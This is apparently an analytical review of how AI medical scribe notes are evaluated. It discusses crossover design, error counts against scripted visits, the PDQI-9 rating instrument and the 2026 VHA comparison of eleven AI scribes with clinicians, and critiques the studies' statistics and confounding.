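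The standard solution is a crossover design that randomizes the order for each participant. If five patients' notes start with the pre-filled version and five with the unaided one, the practice effect adds 0.4 to five of the differences and subtracts 0.4 from the other five. The effect cancels out of the mean but makes the differences more scattered, so the analysis should adjust for order.

Carry-over, in which the effect of one condition persists into the next, is harder to remove. A clinician who has just edited an AI draft that mentions the father's heart attack will probably remember it when writing the unaided note. If this raised the unaided score by 0.6 points for the five patients whose pre-filled note came first, the mean difference across all ten would shrink by 0.3 points. Randomizing the order doesn't help, because the benefit passes mainly in one direction. *Design, Analysis,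 and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes the same problem in drug trials, where some of an active drug's effect lasts into the placebo period and makes the placebo appear to work.

Drug trials deal with this by leaving a washout period between treatments. A clinician could also wait a few weeks before writing the second note, but by then they would have forgotten much of the visit as well as the draft, and would need to work from a recording. Alternatively, two clinicians could write one note each and swap roles from patient to patient. This prevents carry-over, but differences between the clinicians add noise. Researchers can also compare only the note written first for each patient. This avoids carry-over too, but it compares five patients with five others, so the notes are no longer paired.

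The order in which raters read a patient's two notes can affect their ratings. A rater who has just read a full note will spot what is missing from a thin one, but may not notice those gaps if they read the thin note first. Researchers can randomize the reading order or have raters read notes on other patients between the two.

A report on such a study should therefore state who wrote each note, in what order and how far apart. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a 2025 extension of the CONSORT reporting guideline to trials in which whole groups switch treatments, recommends that authors report the sequences, the length of any washout and their view of possible carry-over. *Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials* also checked whether published trials tested for an order effect and used a paired analysis.

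## Counting errors against a script: three studies of simulated visits

When actors perform a scripted visit, researchers know what the patient and clinician said and can check any number of AI-drafted notes against the script. Three American studies published in 2024 and 2025 counted errors this way. In all three, most errors were omissions, but the proportion depended partly on how the researchers counted.

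### How an error count works

A full error count has five steps, although not every study takes all of them:

1. Clinicians write a case, and actors or staff perform it. Some teams script every line, while others give the actors a storyboard to follow.
2. Experts go through the script or transcript and list the facts that a note on the visit should report.
3. The AI system drafts a note from a recording, a live reading or a transcript.
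4. Raters compare the draft with the list and mark each omission, each addition (another name for a hallucination) and each wrong statement. A wrong statement deals with something that did come up but gets it wrong, such as "pain since last week" when the patient said yesterday.
5. Clinicians grade each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

The chest-pain draft that contained 16 of the 20 facts and two invented denials has four omissions and two additions. A clinician grading these errors by severity would probably rate the missing pain score low, and the missing family history and the invented "denies leg swelling" much higher.

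### The same transcript, three times

*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) reports a test at Oregon Health & Science University. Professional actors had performed 14 outpatient visits for conditions that included gastroenteritis, heart failure, pneumonia and a breast mass. Two clinicians on the team listed the reportable facts for each visit. The team then gave ChatGPT-4 a professional transcript of each visit and asked three times for a SOAP note, producing 42 notes. The results are out of date because the model is from 2023, but later researchers reused the visits and the fact lists.

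The notes averaged 23.6 errors per case, ranging from 5.7 to 64.7. Omissions made up 86% of the errors, additions 10.5% and wrong statements 3.2%. The model had an accurate transcript, so none of these errors came from mishearing. One omission was the recommendation to admit the patient with pneumonia to hospital. One addition described the weight loss of the patient with the breast mass as intentional, which nobody had said. Unexplained weight loss can be a sign of cancer, so this addition removed a reason for concern.

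Accuracy was highest in the Objective part of the note, where the median case had 87% of facts correct. It was lowest in the history of the present illness, at 64%. That section is one of the most important for diagnosis because clinicians record many of the pertinent positives and negatives there.

When researchers repeated the request, ChatGPT-4 made different errors each time. Only 53% of the listed facts were correct in all three notes on a visit, nearly 30% were correct in one or two, and about 17% were correct in none. A single note would therefore have contained between 63% and 73% of the facts on average, and researchers who ran the test once could not have known how much of that score would be repeated in a second run. Clinicians can learn to compensate for software that always omits allergies, but if the omissions vary from note to note, they have to check everything.

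The 53% is hard to interpret precisely because the team opened a new chat for each case but made all three requests within it, so the model could draw on its first note when writing the second and third. This may have made the notes more alike than three fresh attempts would have been, or less alike if the model treated a repeated request as a sign that its first answer was unsatisfactory.

### Two commercial scribes at MedStar

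Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial AI scribes at MedStar Health in Washington, DC. A senior physician created scripts by editing transcripts of 11 real outpatient visits, from specialties such as cardiology, pediatrics and urgent care. A researcher read the patient's lines aloud and a medical resident (a physician in specialty training) read the physician's. Two residents read each script for each product, producing 22 notes per product and 44 in total. The residents looked for errors in the drafts, and two reviewers sorted the errors into four types.

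| Type of error | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 55 | 33 |
| Addition | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong statement | 4 | 6 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 66 | 61 |

The 127 errors average 2.9 per note. The residents found no errors in 13 of the 44 drafts. The two products made almost the same number of errors, but 83% of product A's were omissions, compared with 54% of product B's.

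Part of that gap comes from the fourth category, true but irrelevant text, which Kernberg and colleagues did not have. Without that category, omissions would make up 89% of product A's errors and 72% of product B's. A product's omission share can also fall because it makes more errors of other kinds, so the number of omissions per note is a better guide. Product A had 2.5 omissions per note and product B had 1.5.

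Biro and colleagues don't mention using a fact list or grading harm. Without a list, a reviewer has to notice that something is missing, which is much harder than spotting a false statement, so the residents probably overlooked some omissions. Their count of 2.9 errors per note therefore doesn't show that the commercial scribes were eight times as accurate as ChatGPT-4, which had 23.6 errors per case on different visits and was checked against a list.

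### Five products on the Oregon recordings

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, reused the 14 Oregon visits. They credit Kernberg and colleagues with both the encounters and the scoring rubrics, so the two studies share patients and fact lists. The studies also share some authors, since Gold and Mohan worked on both Oregon studies, and Biro and a MedStar colleague, Ratwani, joined the second. Agreement among the three studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent teams.

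The researchers played each recording from a laptop to a phone about a foot away in a quiet room. They tested four commercial products, labelled A to D, and a free one, E, between December 2024 and February 2025. On average, 26% of the listed facts were missing or wrong. The rate ranged from 17% to 23% for the commercial products and was 46% for the free one. Omissions made up 76% of all errors.

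Products A to D also supplied transcripts, which let the researchers see where errors began. The average transcript had 13.9 errors that could have affected the note, but only about a fifth of them did. The language models apparently compensated for many transcription errors, although many of the medication errors seemed to start in the transcript.

Two clinicians then graded each error from 0 to 4 (risk of death), using a scale adapted from one published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. They averaged their two grades and counted any error scoring 2 or more as having potential for moderate-to-severe harm. Cases averaged 3.0 such errors, ranging from none to 21. The free product raised the average, with 6.2 per note compared with 1.4 to 3.0 for the commercial products.

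Thirteen errors could have caused severe harm or death, and nine of these involved omissions. Two products left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The clinicians graded only one error as potentially fatal, in product E's note on a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The physician had said the patient needed immediate admission and an intravenous antibiotic. According to the note, admission would be considered, and antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection.

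| Study | Visits | Notes | How raters found errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 14 | 42 | Experts' fact list | 86% |
| Biro and colleagues | 11 | 44 | Residents' review of the drafts | 83% and 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | The same 14 | 70 | The same fact list | 76% |

### What harm grades add

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* tested seven products on eight acted visits in England. Four doctors graded the seriousness of every error from 1 to 5. Hallucinations were more likely to be serious, with 18.8% receiving an average grade of 4 or more, compared with 5.3% of omissions. But because omissions made up 84% of all errors, they still accounted for 60% of the serious ones, so a reviewer who looked only for hallucinations would miss most of the serious errors.

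Harm grades are still opinions about what might happen. Anderson and colleagues report 98.1% agreement between their two graders, but they counted grades one point apart as agreement, including a 1 and a 2, although only the 2 reaches the threshold for moderate harm. They also divided by the total number of elements, which seems to include the many facts that the products recorded correctly, where the graders had nothing to disagree about.

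Turning the grades into a single score requires another judgment. The English researchers offer one formula in which the score rises in proportion to severity and another in which it rises exponentially. Under the exponential formula, a fatal error scores 146 and a negligible one 4.67, so one fatal error counts as much as about 31 negligible ones. That ratio comes from the formula they chose, not from patient data, and a different formula could change which product looks safest.

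Both sets of grades also apply to unedited drafts. Anderson and colleagues say theirs approximate a worst case, since a clinician might catch the error before signing the note.

### Who decides which facts are reportable?

Doctors disagree considerably about what a note should contain. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five general practitioners listened to 57 acted consultations and marked the errors in five notes for each one. They had the recording and their own jottings but no shared list to check against. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54 for the number of wrong statements and 0.37 for the number of omissions. The researchers attribute the disagreement partly to human error and partly to style, because some doctors document thoroughly and others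 write down only the most important facts.

Even judgments that a statement was wrong were open to dispute. The evaluators had marked several statements in one doctor's note as incorrect, but a senior clinician who reviewed the note found nothing wrong with it. The statements were medical conclusions that the consulting doctor had drawn but the patient had never voiced. Moramarco and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether the task has a single correct answer.

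Savkov and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, proposed their consultation checklists in response. A checklist includes irrelevant facts so that its author doesn't have to decide what belongs in a note. An item is "critical" if omitting it from the note could later lead to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. Before finishing the checklist, its author reads two AI-drafted notes to check that the items are about the right size, and listens to the recording again.

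The raters who used these checklists agreed much more closely, but one clinician had written all 20 of the lists they used. Their agreement shows that three people can apply the same list consistently, but not that a second clinician would have written the same list.

The paper prints two doctors' checklists for one acted visit about a swollen elbow, and they differ in ways that would change a note's score. One doctor marked as critical that the patient first noticed the problem in the shower, and the other marked it irrelevant. One recorded the pertinent negative "no known family history of rheumatoid arthritis", while the other wrote that the patient was unsure. A draft that said "no family history of arthritis" would be right according to the first of these entries and wrong according to the second.

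Ha and colleagues tested six AI scribes without a fixed list of facts to score against, and all six omitted something. Three left out dietary information relevant to the visit, but the raters still scored them as good because the information might have been elsewhere in the patient's chart. Raters using a fact list would have marked three omissions. Some scribes also replaced specific terms with vaguer ones, such as "fracture" for "Colles fracture" (a particular break of the wrist). Whether that counts as present, missing or wrong depends on the scoring rules. Savkov and colleagues count an item as present only if the note reports it in full, whereas Anderson and colleagues have a "partially correct" category.

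Pertinent negatives need particular care, because a scribe that omits them won't be marked down if few of them are on the list. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026), a cardiologist complained of doing a full review of substance use that never appeared in the note. The cardiologist pointed out that a reader may assume nobody asked. None of the three error-counting studies reports its results for negatives separately, so their omission figures don't show how common this problem is.

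### Does a long list inflate omissions?

The number of omissions and their share of errors both depend on which facts are on the list. Suppose someone adds ten facts to the list for the chest-pain visit, including the parking and the daughter's wedding, and the draft mentions none of them. The same draft now has 14 omissions instead of four. Omissions rise from 67% to 88% of its errors, and recall falls from 80% to 53%.

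A checklist that is too short causes the opposite problem, because raters who rely on it alone mark true details as errors. Savkov and colleagues had their raters listen to the recordings after scoring the notes from the checklists. The raters then changed about 4% of their verdicts on whether a statement was correct. Most of these changes were from incorrect to correct, because the note contained a true detail that the checklist lacked.

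Kernberg and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 reported a smaller percentage of facts consistently when the list of facts was longer (p = 0.05). They suggest that the model handled dense information poorly. But accuracy also fell as the transcripts got longer, and 14 cases are too few to tell whether density or length was responsible. Note length may be part of the reason. In the English study, most products wrote notes of about the same length for five-minute and eleven-minute visits, which would leave more out of the longer visits.

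There is some evidence that most facts on the Oregon lists belonged in a note. If many hadn't, the five products Anderson and colleagues tested should often have left out the same ones. But only 4.3% of the listed facts were missed or misreported by all five. That is about a sixth of the average product's error rate, so when one product got a fact wrong, at least one other usually recorded it correctly. This doesn't prove that every listed fact was worth recording, but it makes the omissions harder to dismiss as an artefact of the lists.

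The task also affects what share of errors are omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a system that also used video to record simulated medication histories. Of 2,160 reference data points, such as drug names, strengths and directions, the system got 46 wrong, and only 10 of those were omissions. When a record has a set place for each item, there is less to decide about what to include, and most of the remaining errors are wrong entries. The instructions reviewers receive can also change the share of omissions, so 80% isn't a fixed property of AI scribes.

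### Many errors from few visits

The MedStar study's 127 errors come from only 11 scripts, and they are unevenly spread. Of the 44 notes, 13 had no errors, whereas only two or three would have had none if the errors had fallen at random.

The precision of the study's error rate depends on how much errors cluster within notes and scripts. The average was 2.9 errors per note, with a margin of plus or minus 0.5 if all 127 errors are independent, or 0.8 if only the 44 notes are. But each script produced four notes, and a difficult script may well produce a bad note every time. In the extreme case, where all four notes on a script have the same number of errors, the study effectively has only 11 independent observations. The margin then grows to about 1.8, so the true average could be anywhere from 1.1 to 4.7.

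The same problem affects the p-value of 0.002 that Biro and colleagues report for the difference in error types between the two products. Their test counted each error as a separate observation, but a single script with a lot of irrelevant conversation could have produced many of product B's 15 errors of that kind. The p-value therefore overstates the evidence for a general difference between the products.

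Results can vary widely from one script to another. In the English study, the median number of errors was zero for the headache visit and five for the rash visit. The researchers note that the clinician in the headache visit gave a clear diagnosis and plan, while the diagnosis of the rash was uncertain. In the Oregon study, product D averaged 3.0 potentially harmful errors per note with a standard deviation of 5.4, so a few bad notes probably account for much of the average. A 95% confidence interval for that average, based on 14 visits, would run from about zero to six.

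The error about the patient with pneumonia is another reason for caution. ChatGPT-4 had also written in one of its notes on that visit that the decision to admit would come later, so two systems, tested separately, turned an immediate admission into a possible one. Language models may be generally prone to this mistake, or the physician's wording may have led to it. To find out which, the researchers would need to test other visits with urgent plans. Running the same recording through more products wouldn't help much.

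The choice of cases also affects how many errors are potentially harmful. The Oregon visits include diabetic ketoacidosis, a trapped hernia, colon cancer and reduced fetal movement. A missing fact is more dangerous in such cases than in a routine blood pressure check, so 3.0 potentially harmful errors per note is probably too high for an ordinary clinic day.

Comparisons between products are more reliable, since the Oregon study tested every product on the same recordings. Product E had a significantly higher error rate than each of the other four. A different set of visits might change the size of that gap but probably would not eliminate it.

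### The case for using scripts anyway

The best argument for scripts is that evaluators know exactly what was said in the visit. Pranaat, Mohan and colleagues (2017) made this argument in *Use of Simulation Based on an Electronic Health Records Environment*, which tested human scribes, whom clinics employ to write notes during visits. They contrasted their method with a study of real diabetes visits, in which each note described a different visit and the researchers had no true standard for what the patient and clinician had communicated.

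A recording of a real visit would fill much of that gap, because it also preserves the words. But a script lets researchers control what the visit contains. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits that included 20 mistakes by an interpreter. Two AI scribes carried 55% and 60% of them into their notes. Across both scribes, mistakes in interpreting the patient's words reached the notes 18 of 20 times, compared with 5 of 20 for the clinician's words. Reviewers of real visits would need to understand both languages to notice such mistakes, and might take a long time to find 20. Scripted visits also pose no risk to real patients, and researchers can replay them whenever a company updates its product.

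A known script shows what people said, but evaluators still have to decide what belongs in the note. A script can also make the task too easy. The MedStar physician edited the dialogue for clarity, which would tend to remove speech that the English researchers suspect confuses AI scribes, such as a patient answering "no, no, no, no, yes". When Ha and colleagues added interruptions to their recordings, one of the six scribes put part of an unrelated conversation into the medical note. Their original recordings came from a Canadian family medicine examination and were publicly available. They acknowledge that some products may have been trained on them, which is a reason to keep a script private if it will be used for years.

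None of the three studies scored clinicians' own notes on the same visits, so their error counts can't show whether the AI drafts were worse than a clinician's would have been. Human notes would certainly have had errors too. Moramarco and colleagues included the consulting doctor's note among the software's without telling the evaluators. The doctors' notes averaged 3.9 omissions and 1.3 wrong statements, compared with 6.6 and 3.9 for the software of the time. Pranaat and colleagues had five experienced human scribes take notes on the same three videos. Only 17% of the facts they recorded appeared in all five sets of notes, and 26% appeared in just one.

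## Eleven AI scribes and five acted visits: the Veterans Health Administration comparison

In a study published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) compared notes by eleven AI scribes with notes by clinicians, all written from recordings of five acted visits. The clinicians' notes scored higher on every visit. Raters scored each note from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, using a modified version of the PDQI-9, rather than counting errors.

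### What the PDQI-9 measures

Stetson, Bakken and colleagues published the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9, in 2012 for rating electronic notes written by physicians. A rater scores a note from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on how up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent it is. The total ranges from 9 to 45. A "synthesized" note shows that its author understands the patient's condition and can plan care.

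Two of the items correspond to accuracy and completeness. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, define an accurate note as one that is true and free of incorrect information, and a thorough note as one that documents all the issues of importance to the patient. No item is devoted to pertinent negatives. The definitions don't specify what the rater should check the note against. Stetson's team scored the records without comparing them with the visits, so its raters had little chance of spotting an invented statement.

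Weiner's team recorded 49 real visits at Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) clinics that used no scribes, and scored the clinicians' notes against the transcripts. Thoroughness averaged 3.7, the lowest of the seven items scored, and accuracy averaged 4.0. But only 15 of the 49 notes covered the biomedical issues that patients had raised, and nearly half contained information that the reviewers could not verify from the transcript. So notes can average close to 4 for thoroughness even when most of them omit something the patient brought up.

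Researchers who study AI drafts usually change the list of items. Reddy and colleagues' version drops the "up-to-date" item and adds freedom from hallucination and freedom from bias, making ten items with a maximum score of 50. Tierney, Gayre and colleagues (2024) used an early 50-point version at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. According to Kaiser Permanente, a sample of 35 AI-generated transcripts averaged 48. Several news reports on the VHA study list "comprehensive" among the ten items, probably a mistake for "comprehensible", since "thorough" already covers completeness.

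Other studies have made different changes. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* used eight items and redefined "synthesized" to mean that the note matched the rater's own understanding of the consultation. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports totals out of 40. A total of 37 is very good out of 40 but mediocre out of 50, so comparing studies requires checking the maximum score in each.

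### A separate instrument for AI summaries

The similarly named PDSQI-9 is for a different task, judging AI summaries of a patient's existing notes. Researchers in Wisconsin and elsewhere adapted it from the PDQI-9 and describe it in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025). They removed "up-to-date" and "consistent", which other items already covered, and added two items. One asks whether the summary cites the notes it draws on. The other asks whether it contains stigmatizing language, and is answered yes or no instead of on the five-point scale. Hallucinations lower the score for "accurate", and omissions lower the score for "thorough".

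Seven physicians tested the instrument. The paper reports 779 evaluated summaries, but the language models produced only 200, so 779 must be the number of evaluations. An evaluation typically took about ten minutes, including reading the original notes, much less time than writing a checklist of facts for every visit.

The physicians' agreement depended heavily on the measure. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.575 overall, 0.42 for thoroughness and 0.39 for accuracy. The intraclass correlation, on which 1 is also perfect, was 0.867 overall. This higher figure is for the average of several raters' scores, in which individual differences partly cancel out. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.57, the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.87. The researchers had also told the models to put deliberate mistakes in many of the summaries, and raters agree more easily when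 some texts are terrible than when all of them are fairly good.

The same arithmetic applies to the VHA study, in which six raters scored each note. Their average can be fairly stable even if any two of them often disagree. (On real visits, pairs of raters using another modified PDQI-9 mostly agreed closely, as *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* reports.)

Some researchers now use the PDSQI-9 for AI scribes too. Consultant360 describes a 24-week randomized trial with 66 practitioners that used it to measure note quality. The PDSQI-9's item on citations makes less sense for scribes, because their source is a conversation rather than a set of earlier documents.

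### How the VHA comparison worked

Actors played the patients opposite a real clinician, and the researchers recorded the audio. The five cases were chest pain, acute low back pain, newly diagnosed diabetes, a consultation with a pharmacist and a nurse's follow-up with a heart failure patient, according to Federal Practitioner, a medical news outlet. Each case had 11 notes from AI scribes and three from clinicians, for a total of 70. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports 18 human note-takers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, although three notes on each of five cases comes to only 15.

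Thirty blinded clinicians did the rating. With six raters per case, each of them probably scored the notes on just one case.

Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026) gives the average scores for all five cases:

| Case | Recording | Clinicians | AI scribes | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 | ≤ 0.001 |
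| Chest pain | Patient and clinician masked | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 | ≤ 0.05 |
| Heart failure, nurse care manager | No special condition reported | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 | ≤ 0.05 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 | Not significant |
| New patient (diabetes) | Patient and clinician with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 | Not significant |

Reddy told a meeting of the American College of Physicians that the AI note on the back-pain case was "essentially half as good" as the human one (Melillo, 2026). The AI notes' score is about half the clinicians' score, but the lowest possible score is 10. Measured from that minimum, the AI notes scored 10.3 points and the clinicians' notes 33.8, a ratio of less than a third. Neither ratio means much on a rating scale, so the difference of 23.5 points is safer to quote.

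The two non-significant results do not show that the AI scribes matched the clinicians on those cases. For back pain, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 5.7 points on either side of the estimate. If the estimate for the new-patient case is about as precise, its interval would run from roughly −3 to 9 points, which includes the 7.4-point gap found for chest pain.

The significant results also vary in strength. A Bonferroni correction for five tests, one per case, would lower the significance threshold to 0.01. The back-pain result easily passes. Results elsewhere are reported as "≤ 0.01" where that applies, so the p-values for chest pain and heart failure probably lie between 0.01 and 0.05 and would not pass.

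### A deficit on all ten items

The researchers also pooled the five cases and compared the scores item by item. The AI notes scored lower on all ten. *Study: Human notes best AI scribes across the board* (2026), a news report, gives intervals for the three largest gaps:

| Item | AI score minus clinicians' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | −1.23 | −1.82 to −0.65 |
| Organized | −1.06 | −1.65 to −0.47 |
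| Useful | −1.03 | −1.61 to −0.44 |

The gap was 0.9 points for freedom from hallucination and 0.7 for freedom from bias. It was largest for thoroughness, which fits the error-counting studies, where omissions outnumbered other errors. But the intervals overlap so much that the order of the items could easily have been different with another set of notes.

Reddy and colleagues argue that the consistently lower scores suggest quality gaps that were "broad rather than isolated". That may be right, but the ten scores are not independent, because the same person scores all ten items after reading a note, and someone who thinks a note is poor will tend to mark it down on everything. The bias score may be an example. It isn't obvious why software would write a more biased note than a clinician about a routine back-pain visit, but a generally bad impression of the note would lower that score along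 with the rest.

The back-pain case also strongly influences the pooled figures. Across the five cases, the AI notes trailed by an average of 8.6 points, or 0.86 per item, and back pain accounts for 55% of that gap. Without that case, the average gap would be 4.9 points, or about half a point per item.

### Five visits are still five visits

If each rater scored all 14 notes on a case, the study produced 420 sets of scores, which is a lot of information about five recordings. The scores leave little doubt that these scribes, on average, wrote worse notes than clinicians did on the back-pain recording, and they are quite convincing evidence that clinicians did better overall across the five.

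For a hospital that wants to predict results on future visits, the study has five observations: gaps of 23.5, 7.4, 5.6, 3.3 and 3.1 points. The mean gap is 8.6 points, with a standard deviation of 8.5. A 95% confidence interval for the mean, calculated from these five gaps, runs from −2.0 to 19.2 (p = 0.09). The sign test gives p = 0.0625, the smallest value it can produce with five pairs.

Leaving out the back-pain case lowers the mean gap to 4.9 points but makes the result significant, with an interval of 1.6 to 8.1, even though that case was the clinicians' biggest win. With all five cases included, the one extreme value inflates the standard deviation so much that the t test can't distinguish the mean from zero. Dropping a case after seeing its score isn't a legitimate way to get a smaller p-value, but the change in the result shows how little a t test on five uneven gaps can settle.

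The published intervals seem to apply only to these five recordings. For the three items with the largest gaps, they extend about 0.6 points on either side of the estimate. Treating the visit as the unit of analysis would give the average item an interval of about 1.1 points on either side. So the researchers probably treated the five visits as fixed and allowed only for variation among notes and raters.

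For the back-pain case, the interval around the clinicians' average of 43.8 runs from 37.4 to 50.3. The upper end is above the maximum score, so the statistical model apparently didn't account for that limit. The interval for the difference, 17.9 to 29.2, is narrower than it would be if the two averages were independent. This suggests that the model correctly accounted for the same raters having scored both kinds of note.

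Recruiting another 30 raters would hardly improve the estimate for visits in general. If the true standard deviation is close to 8.5 points, researchers would need about 34 visits, chosen in a sensible way, to estimate the average gap to within three points. *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human*, an Australian study that also applied a modified PDQI-9 to simulated consultations, took its cases from a professional college's examination bank, so at least the evaluators did not write the cases themselves.

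The VHA cases reflect common reasons for a primary care visit, but four of the five recordings involved noise, masks or accents. Average results across the five cases represent ordinary clinic visits only if about 80% of those visits have similar problems.

### Did the noise cause the worst result?

Federal Practitioner reports that the AI scribes struggled especially with background noise and masks. The scores fit that description, but the noisy recording was also the only one about back pain, and in most accounts the only masked conversation was also the only one about chest pain. Any difference between those cases and the others could come from the sound, the medical content, the length of the conversation or the way the actors spoke. Statisticians call this confounding, and no analysis of these five recordings can separate the possible causes.

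The heart-failure case shows why the recording conditions can't be assumed to cause the gaps between AI and clinician notes. Reports mention no noise, mask or accent in that recording, yet the AI notes trailed the clinicians' by 5.6 points, compared with 3.3 and 3.1 points in the two cases with accents. A more plausible explanation is that a nurse's follow-up visit calls for a different kind of note. The clinicians' notes also had their lowest average score on this case.

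The people involved also varied. If each rater scored only one case, harsh raters could have widened the gap in one case and lenient ones could have narrowed it in another. Each case had only three human notes, so one unusually good or bad writer could have moved the clinicians' average by several points.

Noise is still the most likely explanation for most of the back-pain result. Back pain is an ordinary complaint, and the same 11 products averaged between 32.8 and 38.7 on the other recordings. The clinicians wrote their best-scoring notes from the same noisy recording, so people, at least, could hear the necessary information. But a hospital can't infer from one recording with one kind of noise how loud a waiting room has to be before its scribe fails. Accounts of the recording also differ. Melillo writes that the patient and physician in the worst case wore masks too. If so, even this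 recording combines two possible causes.

Researchers could separate the causes with little extra work by recording each visit in quiet and then mixing in the noise, so that both versions contain exactly the same words. Five visits would yield ten recordings and five paired differences, each showing how noise affected the notes on one conversation. The 11 scribes would produce 110 notes instead of 55. Different clinicians would have to write from the quiet and noisy versions, because anyone who had heard the quiet one would remember it when listening to the other. For accents and masks, actors would have to perform the same script again.

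### Finished notes against raw drafts

The human note-takers worked from a recording, with no patient in front of them and no others waiting, an advantage clinicians rarely have. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that these were not real-world conditions. They also note that none of the note-takers was a professional scribe, and that professionals might have done even better.

It is hard to say how much the calmer conditions helped. The notes that Weiner and colleagues scored came from ordinary VA clinics and averaged 4.2 across seven items, while those by Reddy's clinicians averaged 4.1 across ten. The raters, items and visits all differed between the two studies, so the comparison mostly shows that a PDQI-9 score means little on its own.

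A comparison within the same visits is more useful. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* scored 18 pairs of outpatient notes, each with an AI note and the clinician's own note on the same appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes scored 0.17 points lower for accuracy but 0.78 higher for organization and 0.61 higher for thoroughness, two of the items on which the VHA's scribes were furthest behind. Time pressure on the clinicians could explain part of this reversal from the VHA results, but so could a better product or clearer sound.

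The VHA raters also compared finished human notes with unedited AI drafts. Taylor Anderson, who led the study of five products on the Oregon recordings, told Federal Practitioner that this leaves out the common case where a clinician corrects the draft before it enters the chart. Reddy and colleagues sensibly conclude that AI notes are drafts that need review and editing, but their study did not test whether editing would close the gap or how long it would take. That would have required a third set of notes, in which clinicians edited the AI drafts, preferably under the same time limit as colleagues writing from scratch.

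### Which products, and when?

The study was part of a VA competition, so the scribes were probably early-2024 versions. Fox's *VA launches $1M AI tech challenge to address clinician burnout* describes a 120-day "tech sprint" to develop software that drafts notes from visits. The contest was over by June 2024, when Microsoft's *DAX Copilot AI-powered solution wins AI Tech Sprint to reduce clinician burnout* (2024) announced the company's win. If the researchers collected the AI notes during the contest, the results were almost two years old on publication. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so a hospital can't tell from these results whether a current product would score 20 on the back-pain recording.

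ExecutiveGov lists 15 finalists in that part of the competition, including Abridge, DeepScribe and the Microsoft subsidiary Nuance. The 11 scribes in the study may well have come from this list, but the researchers' contracts prevent them from interpreting the results for specific vendors.

This leaves a large gap in the findings, because an average can hide very different performances. The back-pain score of 20.3 could mean that all 11 products wrote poor notes, or that seven failed completely and scored the minimum of 10 while four scored about 38. A clinic with noisy rooms should avoid AI scribes in the first case and choose carefully among them in the second. Anderson and colleagues showed that one of their five products had a much higher error rate than the rest, even though they identified the products only by letters.

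### The argument for vendor-neutral testing

Reddy told the same meeting that almost every earlier study had covered a single vendor or an institution that had adopted its product, and that few had assessed the quality of the notes in much depth. He and his colleagues argue that independent, vendor-neutral evaluation is essential before large-scale use. Reddy would also repeat the tests during and after the rollout, which makes sense for software that companies update frequently.

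Scores from organizations that have adopted a scribe tend to be high. The average was 48 out of 50 for Kaiser Permanente's 35 transcripts, and Permanente Medicine's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* reports an average of 4.35 out of 5 from 1,252 questionnaires about draft notes. The scribes in the VHA study averaged about 3.3 per item.

That difference doesn't prove that adopters are lenient. Clinicians who fill in a questionnaire about their own visits may differ from those who ignore it, and real visits may be easier to document than recordings chosen to be difficult. Brunner and colleagues also found lower scores in simulated visits than other researchers had reported from clinics, and they describe their simulation as a deliberate stress test. Still, a buyer who has only the adopters' figures can't tell whether high scores reflect a good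 product or lenient raters. An independent test on shared recordings resolves this if the buyer can see which product earned which score. The VHA study was independent of any single vendor, but its contracts prevented it from giving buyers that information.

### Tierney and Lee on what quality should mean

Aaron Tierney and Kristine Lee of the Permanente Medical Group wrote an editorial accompanying the study. Both also co-wrote the Kaiser Permanente evaluation that produced the average of 48. They acknowledge that the findings may slow the growing acceptance of AI scribes, but argue that note quality has to be weighed against the apparent reductions in burnout and paperwork. Reddy's study can't inform that trade-off because it compared the quality of the notes, not the time clinicians spent on them. Correcting drafts more carefully also reduces the time a scribe saves.

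Tierney and Lee want future studies to measure real-world performance instead of using standardized cases. This would make the results more relevant to clinics, and researchers could still compare products directly. With the patient's consent, they can play a recording of a real visit to 11 scribes as easily as a recording of an actor.

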